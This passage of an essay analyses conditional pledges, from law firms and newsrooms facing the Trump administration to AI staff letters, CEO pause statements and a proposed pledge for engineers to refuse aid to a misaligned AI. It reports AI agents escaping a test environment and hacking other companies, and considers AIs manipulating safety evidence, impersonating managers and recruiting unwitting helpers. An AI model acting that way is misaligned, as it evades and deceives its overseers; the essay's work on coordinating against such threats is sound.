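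From March 2025 President Trump signed a series of executive orders against law firms. The orders directed agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and look for government contracts to cancel, including those held by the firms' clients. The administration accused the firms of abusing the legal system for political ends and of racial discrimination through their diversity programmes. The first order, on 6 March, targeted Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The firm sued within a week.

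Paul Weiss, the next firm to receive an order, settled six days later. It promised $40 million of free legal work for causes that both it and the administration supported, and Trump withdrew the order. Brad Karp, the firm's chairman, explained in an email to colleagues that the order could easily have destroyed the firm. Winning in court wouldn't have been enough, he wrote, because clients would still have seen the firm as out of favour with the government. He had hoped that other firms would support Paul Weiss, but he said some had instead approached its clients and tried to hire its lawyers.

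Eight more firms had made deals by 11 April, without waiting for an order against them. Together, the nine firms promised $940 million of free legal work. They generally said they were protecting their clients and staff, and that the terms fitted principles they already held.

Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey joined Perkins Coie in suing. They argued that the government was unconstitutionally punishing them for their choice of clients and colleagues, and that people would struggle to find lawyers willing to oppose the government. By the end of June 2025, federal judges had struck down all four orders, and the government appealed.

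### The news organisations that refused

The Pentagon told every news organisation with passes to the building to accept new rules by 14 October 2025 or return the passes. Under the rules, officials could treat a journalist who sought unauthorised information as a security risk, even if the information wasn't classified. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said access to the Pentagon was a privilege and not a right. His department called the rules common sense for protecting national security, and said journalists only had to acknowledge that they understood them.

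News organisations replied that asking officials for information they haven't been told to release is an ordinary part of reporting. Many, including the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and the conservative channel Newsmax, announced their refusal in the days before the deadline. On the final day ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC and Hegseth's former employer, Fox News, issued a joint statement calling the policy unprecedented and a threat to core protections for journalism. The pro-Trump channel One America News was among the few to accept. Dozens of reporters handed in their passes the next day.

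The refusal held, but the Pentagon didn't back down. A week later the department announced a new press corps drawn from outlets that had accepted the rules. The *New York Times* sued in December.

### Why one group held together better than the other

Timing may be part of the explanation. The news organisations all faced the same deadline, so each could expect the others to be deciding at the same time. The administration approached the law firms one after another. Paul Weiss had to choose within days, when only one other firm had gone to court and no judge had given a final ruling. Each time a firm settled, the next had less reason to expect others to resist with it. This resembles the cascade in Granovetter's model.

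The journalists also refused publicly, so by the last day an undecided editor could have read a long list of rivals who had already said no. The law firms negotiated in private, and the public learned of a deal only after a firm had agreed to it.

The law firms also received separate offers, and their rivals could gain from their trouble. A firm that settled kept its clients and might pick up some from a firm that fought. Outlets that accepted the Pentagon's rules could hope for exclusive access, but it offered every outlet the same text, and no large outlet could get better terms by giving in first.

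But the stakes also differed, and that alone could explain the outcomes. A Pentagon pass is useful to a news organisation, while Karp believed his firm's survival was in question. Many journalists also thought that accepting the rules would compromise their work, so they might have refused even if every rival had signed. With only two groups and so many differences between them, nobody can tell how much the common deadline or the public announcements contributed.

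Unity also didn't determine who got what they wanted. The four law firms that sued each won in the trial court, because a judge can strike down an order against one firm regardless of what the others do. Almost all the journalists refused, but the Pentagon could fill the press room with other people, so those who refused still lost their passes.

### What a threshold pledge could have added

A pledge would probably have been most useful to the large law firms. In April 2025 more than 500 firms signed a court brief in support of Perkins Coie, but few of the very largest did. Some of the others may have been willing to sign only if firms their own size did too. A secret contract like Cashman's, binding only once, say, 30 of the 50 largest firms had signed it, would have suited them.

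The terms of a pledge would have affected how easy it was to keep and enforce. A promise to sign a brief would have been easy to keep, because signing is a single public act. A promise to make no separate deal with the government would have gone further, and the other signers would probably have noticed a breach, because the administration publicised its settlements. Karp's complaint points to a third promise, that firms would leave a targeted firm's clients alone. This would have been the hardest to enforce, because a partner can call a client without anyone else knowing. Competition law might also have forbidden it, as an agreement between rivals not to compete for business.

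The firms would have needed to sign the pledge before the first executive order. Paul Weiss settled six days after receiving its order, and the founder of Spartacus.app found that opportunities often passed before anyone could organise a campaign. But in February 2025 a managing partner might not have seen any reason to sign.

The news organisations needed a pledge less, because their public statements already did most of what a pledge would have done. A pledge might have helped them later, once the Pentagon had new outlets in the building and the old ones were missing stories. Each then had to keep refusing week after week, knowing that a rival might quietly ask for its pass back.

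## Conditional pledges among AI researchers and companies

The law firms and news organisations had no joint pledge ready when they came under pressure. People who work in AI have had more warning, and since 2023 they have signed several letters about what their employers should do. Most of these letters only state a view or make a demand. A conditional pledge commits each signer to a specific action, such as three months away from work, once enough others have made the same promise.

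### The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave together

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Monday, staff published a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reversed the decision and resigned. Tech Monitor reported that day that 505 of 700 employees had signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of the day. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had sat on the board that removed Altman and now regretted it. Altman returned as chief executive within days.

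The letter wasn't an assurance contract, because its threat depended on what the directors did and not on how many people signed. But the signature count was public and rose so quickly that anyone still hesitating could see that most of the company had signed.

Microsoft had also made it safe to sign, because an employee who quit could expect similar work under the same boss even if few colleagues followed. It had already hired Altman to lead a new research team, and the staff wrote that it had promised positions for all of them, "should we choose to join" (quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*). Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Salesforce's chief executive was trying to recruit them too.

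A safe place to go would make an engineer in case A much more willing to refuse. Without one, she refuses only if she thinks the chance of blocking the AI is at least 2/3. If the refuge were worth 15 points to refusers even when the AI won, she would refuse at any chance above 1/3. If it were worth 20 points, as much as the AI gives its helpers, any chance at all would be enough. In case B she would still gain by helping.

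Nobody had to carry out the threat, so it's impossible to know how many of the 747 would have moved. They were also threatening to do the same work for somebody else, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the work.

### A walkout that would need signers at every company

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, is the closest thing to a refusal pledge for AI researchers. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company also signed. The proposal lists seven frontier companies, meaning those building the most advanced models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The author hasn't set N and K yet, because he or she first wants to survey researchers about what they would accept. The author can't run the scheme at present and has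 offered it to anyone willing to run it.

Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company rules, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would check their names and employers, and reveal the names only if the condition was met. It would show a running count for each company under a label such as "Org A", though an employer could probably guess which count was its own. The author hopes that even a pledge that never took effect would help by showing how many researchers were willing to give something up.

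The condition deals with the fear that a walkout at one company would only help its rivals. But it means weak support at any one company stops the walkout everywhere. If each of the seven had an 80 percent chance of producing N signers, independently of the others, the chance of all seven doing so would be only 21 percent. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise that to 33 percent. The author asks whether Western researchers would still take part in that case.

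The fixed period should make the promise easier to keep. In the earlier example, 75 engineers refused to work, and their number fell too low after about 207 days. After 90 days, about 69 would still be refusing. But an employer would know when its staff were coming back and might decide to wait.

The author has no real solution for checking where people work. The website would have to confirm, for example, that a signer worked at Google DeepMind without Google finding out, and the author doubts that anyone can authenticate a work email address without risk. Cashman's encrypted signatures could hide who had signed, but someone would still have to check who was eligible. The survey would have the same problem and would probably need approval from a research ethics board.

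Signers could also lose their pay or their jobs, and some have too little saved to go without a salary. A foreign researcher on an American H-1B work visa who was fired for walking out would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. This could affect many people. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad, although some of these researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents. Researchers in China might attract the government's attention and face worse than dismissal. Microsoft's offer of jobs removed most of the financial risk for OpenAI's staff in 2023, but a rival company has little reason to hire researchers who have promised not to do the work it needs.

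The proposal drew one reply, from a reader who doubted that a walkout would achieve much. The reader suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case signers should promise to work on safety instead of merely stopping. The reader also estimated that companies they considered untrustworthy were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need help from people at xAI. The author replied that companies were still generally thought to need their researchers, but agreed that time might be running out for a walkout to have a major effect. Anthropic's own figures, reported by Quartz (2026) in June, give some support to that worry, with its AI, Claude, accounting for more than 80 percent of contributions to the company's code.

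### "Pacing the Frontier" asked its signers for nothing more

Two months later, many more AI employees signed a milder document, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, and wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures, and Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 in early August.

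The statement sets no condition or threshold, and its signers don't promise to do anything. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that careful wording helped it win so much support. People could sign if they wanted the option of slowing down later, even if they didn't think it was time yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, objected that the wording played down the danger. Both may be right, since a blunter letter would probably have had fewer signatures.

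John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is useful to a researcher who had thought she was unusual in worrying. But from a signature she could learn only that a colleague wanted the government to prepare, and she would need to know much more than that before walking out.

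Only a small share of the workforce signed even this mild request. Mowshowitz reproduces an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These figures cover all staff, from researchers to sales, and senior scientists seem to have signed at much higher rates. The saved list had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, so a walkout pledge with the same pattern of support could have failed because of xAI alone.

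Of the 1,134 people who signed the letter on the first day, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed under their own names. Some people may prefer privacy out of habit, but a pledge to defy an employer would give them far more reason to stay anonymous.

Another letter in 2026, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked Google and OpenAI to stand together against pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how it could use their AI. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed it, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement it had turned down. The signers saw the danger that Karp had complained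 of among law firms, where rivals went after a targeted firm's business. But they made no promise about what they would do if their employers signed such a deal.

### Company leaders who would slow down if others did

Stop the AI Race, a protest group, has asked the chief executive of each AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other company does the same. SFist (2026) reported that, according to the group, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. By July the group was asking each company to pause on the condition that every other major lab in the world "credibly" does the same. The writer Robin Sloan explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he admired the demand's elegance enough to join a march.

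If each chief executive promises to pause once all the others have paused, they can all keep their word without anyone pausing. An assurance contract avoids this problem because signatures alone trigger the commitment. The companies would need to add to their pledge that everyone pauses on a fixed date after the last signature.

Anthropic set out stricter terms for a pause in June 2026. Quartz reported the company's view that several well-resourced companies, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Lawfare quoted Anthropic as saying that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Lawfare warned that competition law might forbid such an agreement between rivals.

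A security incident then made the question more urgent. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. In September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

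Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps and committed Anthropic to the first regardless of what others did. Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

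Three of Dario Amodei's rivals backed him the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls for a slowdown would look like an attempt to have rules written in their own favour.

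In November Amodei moved from agreement towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Parekh (2026), Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the limit on self-improvement internally. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

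| Statement | Condition for slowing down | How many others | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race's demand, July | Every other major company pauses | All, worldwide | "Credibly", no method given |
| Anthropic, June | Others stop on the same terms | Several, in several countries | Companies verify one another |
| Amodei, September | Agreement among companies, with government help | No figure | Evaluators inside each company |
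| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, September | None stated | No figure | None stated |
| Amodei, November | Mainly a new law | Companies the law covers | Audits and evaluators |

None of the leaders' statements is a contract that another company could bring into force by signing. Amodei's evaluators come closest to solving the verification problem, but they would have nothing definite to verify until somebody set a pace. Even so, Sacks's dare seems a poor test of sincerity, because a company that would gladly slow down alongside its rivals may have good reason not to do so alone.

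*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for a prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way. In the baseline case, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the labs race and 4.1 percent if they coordinate fully. Making every lab devote a quarter of its effort to safety lowers the chance only to 53.6 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. On 29 September the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed an agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The paper predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much effort to put into research.

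*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about companies that care only about profit. In its model, the leading firm can race to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. It can pause because the rival also wants to avoid a disaster. If two firms are level, both pause when they are only slightly beyond the safe point but race when they are far beyond it. If the model is roughly right, companies should make their agreement early.

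People who doubt that such pledges could last usually point to China. Amodei wrote that democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. But that lead may still allow a short pause with few signers. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argued in November that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down for about a month without risking the lead. Another user pointed out that a Chinese model released in October had roughly matched the score an OpenAI model reached in April, which suggests a lag of about six months. A pledge among three companies would be far easier to complete than one that needed every major lab.

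Some older designs have a clearer trigger. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses that promise alongside a scheme in which several companies hire the same auditor. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the auditor would tell the others, and all of them would pause certain work. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, sets out the idea in five steps. Companies would know in advance what they had promised and who would decide when it applied, whereas none of the 2026 statements specifies both.

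### A march that needs 100,000 people

*March to Stop Superintelligence* invites people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, and aim to give at least a month's notice. They argue that a large march can be powerful but a small one may send the wrong message. *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, by the page's designer, makes a similar case and adds that it isn't obvious small protests are worth the effort.

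In May 2026 the counter showed 1,056 pledges, about 1 percent of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked only to hear about the march, so most of those who left their details hadn't promised to come. MIRI was still inviting pledges that summer.

The count may be low for reasons other than the threshold. Many sympathisers may never have seen the page, and travelling to Washington is expensive for most of them. The pledge has no deadline, and the organisers say it may take months or years to fill. Leaving the date open has avoided a public failure, but early signers may move or lose interest, as many Free State Project signers seem to have done. A single high threshold also rules out a smaller march, which might have recruited people for a larger one.

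Other campaigners set a date instead of a minimum number of participants. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people across the United States to walk out on 20 October 2026. Organisers who set a date can be sure that something will happen, but each participant risks being one of very few.

### No known pledge to refuse a misaligned AI

There doesn't seem to be any public pledge, conditional or otherwise, to refuse help to an AI that has already turned against its makers. The existing pledges and letters are about how companies build AI, or how governments should control it. A successful walkout or slowdown might reduce the chance that people need a refusal pledge, but it wouldn't settle how they should respond if a misaligned AI made them offers.

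The OpenAI letter shows that most of an AI company's staff can take the same side within a day. It may be a poor guide to how they would treat an AI's offers, because in 2023 Microsoft was offering jobs to the staff who rebelled, whereas a misaligned AI would reward those who gave in. "Pacing the Frontier" shows that more than a thousand AI employees will sign a statement that commits them to nothing. The walkout proposal hasn't yet collected signatures that would show how many would accept a real sacrifice.

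The walkout is meant for researchers who make AI more capable, but a misaligned AI, once built, might depend instead on technicians who replace servers or people who rent it buildings. Few of them would have signed any of these letters, and an organiser would have trouble listing them. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July apparently did so without recruiting anyone.

The easiest way to start a refusal pledge may be to add a clause to a walkout pledge. An organiser who had already verified several hundred researchers could ask them to promise, on the same terms, not to restore access or computing power to an AI acting outside its makers' control. The signers would first have to agree on how to recognise such an AI, since it could send requests in their manager's name.

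## How many must refuse, and what counts as helping

A refusal pledge must state how many signatures bring it into force and what the signers must then refuse to do. The number is easy to calculate once the drafter knows how many people the AI needs. Describing what to refuse is harder, because honest signers may disagree about whether an AI is misaligned, and some may help it without realising.

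### Setting the threshold

In the example of 100 engineers, the AI needs 40 helpers, so blocking it takes 61 refusals. Suppose everyone who doesn't sign helps the AI, and a tenth of the signers may break their word. The pledge then needs 61 / 0.9 = 67.8 signatures, so K must be 68. (Cashman's formula for signers who recant gives the same answer if the organiser has no core of people to trust completely.)

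If each of the 68 signers has a 10 percent chance of breaking her word, independently of the others, the chance that at least 61 keep it is only 63 percent. With 73 signers, the chance rises to 97 percent, so an organiser who can get five more signatures should probably wait for them.

The number of signatures needed depends even more on the assumption about non-signers. If a quarter of them would refuse anyway, 56 signatures are enough, and if half would, 28 are enough. Some people who would refuse may stay off the list only because they fear a leak. But an organiser who set K at 28 would be relying mostly on people who had declined to promise anything.

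### When a handful of helpers is enough

Suppose the AI needs only 3 of the 100 engineers, so 98 must refuse. Even if all 100 sign the pledge and each has a 5 percent chance of breaking her word, the refusal holds only about 12 percent of the time, because on average five signers give in and the AI needs three. For the refusal to hold 90 percent of the time, each signer would have to be about 99 percent likely to keep her word.

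The table shows how the odds change with the size of the group, assuming that everyone signs and that people break their word independently.

| People who could help | Helpers the AI needs | Chance that each signer gives in | Chance that refusal holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 30% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 30% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1% | 0.3% |
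| 5 | 3 | 5% | 99.9% |

A larger pool of potential helpers helps the refusers if the AI needs a fixed share of the pool, but hurts them if it needs a fixed number of people. Needing few helpers is an advantage to the AI only when it has many people to choose from. If only five people can do a job and the AI needs three of them, a pledge among those five is very strong.

The AI may also need several kinds of worker at once. Suppose it needs at least one electrician, one network engineer and one security guard, and there are ten of each. The refusers win if all ten people in any one trade refuse. If each person has a 5 percent chance of giving in, a given trade holds out 60 percent of the time, but at least one of the three holds out 94 percent of the time.

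Employers could create such bottlenecks on purpose. Anthropic (2026) lists security plans from October 2024, including a rule that several people must authorise access to a model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model. If any one of 100 engineers can restore an AI's access to its servers, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving in, the chance that at least one will is 99 percent. If three of five named people must agree to restore access, the chance is about 0.1 percent. However, an AI that could hack the authorisation system wouldn't need to persuade any of them.

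Threshold pledges suit cases where the AI needs a large share of a workforce, or depends on small groups that an organiser can enrol completely. They fail where the AI needs only a few people and almost anyone could do the work. An AI that needs three people to carry boxes can ask everyone on a gig-work site, and no organiser could sign up all of them.

### Signers who give in together

Engineers who work together hear the same news and may receive the same threats, so they are unlikely to break their promises independently. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crisis in which each signer has a 41 percent chance of giving in, and that otherwise each has a 1 percent chance. Each signer's overall chance of giving in is still 5 percent. But if all 100 have signed and the AI needs 40 of them, the chance that refusal holds is about 94 percent, compared with almost 100 percent if they decided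 independently.

If the AI needs only 3 helpers, correlated defection raises the chance that the pledge holds from 12 to 83 percent, because most of the broken promises fall in the same few crises and nearly everyone keeps their promise in calmer times. Correlation therefore does harm mainly in cases where a pledge would otherwise work well.

An organiser shouldn't take much comfort from the 94 percent, because the AI might be able to start the crisis itself. If 41 percent of signers gave in, the pledge would need 104 signers to have 61 left on average.

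### As machines replace people

Each job that a machine takes over reduces the number of people the AI needs, and so increases the number who must refuse.

| Helpers the AI needs | Refusals needed | Signatures needed if a tenth break their word |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | 68 |
| 30 | 71 | 79 |
| 20 | 81 | 90 |
| 11 | 90 | 100 |
| 10 | 91 | 102, but there are only 100 engineers |

If the AI's need for people halved every year, from 40 to 20 to 10, the pledge would be useless within two years. The organiser should therefore base K on how many people the AI will need when the signers have to refuse, which may be long after they sign. A pledge that took effect at 68 signatures would fail if the AI needed only 30 helpers by then.

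Researchers may lose their leverage before technicians do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes among its danger levels an AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. If the company had such an AI, a walkout by those researchers would do little to slow it, but it might still need technicians to replace broken servers by hand.

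### Deciding that an AI is misaligned

If engineers pledge to refuse "a misaligned AI", each must judge whether the AI making her an offer is misaligned. Suppose a fifth of the signers decide that it isn't and carry on working, and a tenth of the rest break their word. The threshold K then has to rise from 68 to 85. The signers who decide the AI isn't misaligned don't think they have broken their promise, so penalties and appeals to honour wouldn't get them to refuse.

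The pledge could instead name an event that triggers the refusal. A narrow trigger might be a joint statement by the AI's developer and a government that they have lost control of it. A broad one might be any attempt by the AI to get money, access or computing power without permission. OpenAI's agents would have set off the broad trigger, but probably not the narrow one, when they broke into other companies in July 2026.

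To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a misaligned AI seeks the engineers' help. The narrow trigger catches 40 percent of these cases and goes off by mistake in 0.1 percent of other years. Four in five of its alarms are real, but it misses most of the dangerous AIs. The broad trigger catches 90 percent and goes off by mistake in 10 percent of other years, so only one alarm in twelve is real. The engineers would repeatedly refuse to run useful systems, and many would probably stop taking part after a few false alarms.

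Somebody also has to announce that the trigger has been met. The developer knows the most about the AI but has the most to lose by admitting that it is out of control. A government might be slow, or might be considering an offer from the AI. Independent evaluators who already work inside AI companies seem better placed than either, but the AI could have altered the evidence they see. Anthropic warns that AI systems used widely inside AI companies could manipulate the evidence used to assess their safety. A panel of evaluators would need some sources that the AI couldn't easily reach, such as paper records and in-person interviews with staff.

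The panel would also have to be quick, since an AI could contact all 100 engineers in minutes. The drafters could set a deadline of, say, 48 hours after a signer reports an incident, and have the refusal begin provisionally if the panel hasn't ruled by then. Otherwise the AI could prevent the refusal just by stopping the panel from meeting.

### What counts as helping

A promise to do nothing that benefits the AI would be impossible to keep. An electricity worker who keeps a city's lights on may also power the AI's servers, and a technician may be unable to cut off the AI without cutting off a hospital that uses the same data centre. Most signers would break such a promise on the first day without meaning to, and nobody could then tell an ordinary breach from a serious one.

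A short list of forbidden acts would be easier to follow. Signers could promise not to restore the AI's access to a network, supply it with computers, repair equipment it controls, or recruit other people for it. The AI would look for useful jobs that weren't on the list, so the panel would need the power to add them.

Even a careful signer might help the AI without knowing it. Krook's gig workers don't know what their task is part of, and an engineer might mistake an AI's message for an instruction from her manager. She hasn't broken her promise, but the AI still gets the work. If the AI can fool a tenth of the signers who would otherwise have refused, K rises again, from 85 to 95.

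K started at 68, which allowed only for broken promises. The other 27 signatures make up for people who are confused or unconvinced, so clear wording could help as much as a long recruitment drive. For example, signers could promise to confirm in person any request to give a system more access. That would slow their ordinary work but make impersonation much harder.

### What companies learned from if-then commitments

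AI companies have already made promises that apply only once an AI becomes dangerous. Holden Karnofsky described the approach in a 2024 primer on "if-then commitments" for the Carnegie Endowment. Under these commitments, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and companies began publishing such policies later that year.

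His main example is a model that can advise people on making chemical or biological weapons. He suggests drawing the line at a model that would give a malicious person with a college education and no special expertise a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. That person might have about $50,000 and six months. Once a model crossed the line, its developer could release it only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. Because tests are imprecise, he would let these protections start when a model came near the line.

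Karnofsky points out that people can support such a commitment without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. This would help a refusal pledge too. An engineer who thinks AI will never turn on its makers doesn't expect to have to keep the promise, so she can sign the same text as a colleague who expects AI to do so next year.

But testers can try to measure what a model can do before anyone uses it, while a refusal pledge depends on what an AI is trying to do, which it may hide. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, suggested that companies might have to base some triggers on incident reports because it was getting harder to design tests that models would fail. Incidents would probably suit a refusal pledge better than tests, but the signers would have to wait for something to go wrong.

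By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight for halting development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described one of the firmest promises, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow alone. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

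The company had also found its own triggers hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic also revised its definition of dangerous progress in automated AI research twice in the five months after the rewrite, and admitted that the definition had "proven difficult to operationalize".

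If a company with full access to its own models can't tell whether they have crossed a line it drew itself, 100 engineers are unlikely to do better with a vague word like "misaligned". They would also find it harder to correct a bad definition, since everyone would have to sign again. The pledge should probably keep the basic promise unchanged and let the panel revise the details.

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that a promise is weak if the company that made it can rewrite it when it becomes hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. That last view goes too far, because by Anthropic's own account the old policy pushed it to build stronger protections against misuse, which it put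 in place in May 2025.

The commitments that remain in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, look rather like an assurance contract. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match their safety measures, delaying its own models if necessary. It makes no firm promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind. The threshold is therefore every serious competitor, and a single one can stop the commitment from taking effect.

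Anthropic is free to pause but not obliged to, and it has since chosen to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in November the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though no incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore slow down without having promised to, but competitors can't plan around a decision they can't predict.

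Some if-then commitments also have an escape clause. Karnofsky suggests that a company might stop following its commitments if a rival without any was close to building a more capable model. A similar clause in the refusal pledge could release the signers once fewer than 61 people were refusing, since refusing would then achieve nothing. The clause would make the pledge safer to sign but easier to destroy. With 68 signers, eight defections would release the other 60, and a convincing rumour of eight defections might have the same effect.

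### A treaty that separates scrutiny from stopping

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty with a trigger that is easier to measure. The treaty would require strict oversight of any AI trained with more than a set amount of computation. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model, its security and its developer's management, and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

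Computation is a rough guide to danger, but it is much easier to detect than an AI's goals. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and several include regular revisions as developers learn to build more capable AI with less computation.

The treaty's two stages would also work for the engineers. A broad trigger, such as an unauthorised attempt by the AI to gain access, could start a 48-hour period in which signers gave it nothing new but kept existing services running. A full refusal would begin only if the panel then confirmed the danger. A false alarm would therefore cause two days of inconvenience.

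The reviewers also describe a dispute over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that their models are safe. If the engineers had to prove an AI misaligned before refusing its requests, the AI could keep them arguing for months. They could instead promise to refuse any AI operating outside its developer's control until the panel cleared it. An engineer would then only need to check whether somebody responsible had authorised the AI's request, which is easier than working out the AI's goals. This promise wouldn't protect anyone from a misaligned AI that its developer still trusted.

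### When to sign

The safest time to sign is well before the AI seems likely to win, when it has little power to punish anyone. But an engineer has little reason to sign that early. Suppose the AI is certain to seek the engineers' help, and she thinks each colleague is 60 percent likely to sign. On the earlier figures, signing then gains her about 6.5 points on average, and she loses 1 point to the trouble of signing. If she thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the AI will seek their help, the gain shrinks to about 0.3 points and she doesn't sign. She signs only if she thinks that chance is above about 15 percent.

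Signing may be too risky by the time the danger is obvious, because an AI close to victory may well be able to find out who has signed. By then, an engineer may also have lost confidence that her colleagues will refuse to help the AI. The best time to sign is after the danger starts to seem real and before the AI can read the list of signatories, but there may be no such time.

Anthropic's experience is a reason not to wait for certainty. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher danger levels, the world would clearly see the risks and governments would help. Two and a half years later, it reported that the evidence was still ambiguous and that governments had moved slowly. Amodei has written that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gave no test for deciding that.

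It would help to make early signing almost effortless, perhaps by offering the pledge to new employees with their other paperwork. If signing lowered an engineer's payoff by 0.1 points instead of 1, she would sign even if she put the chance of ever needing the pledge at 2 percent.

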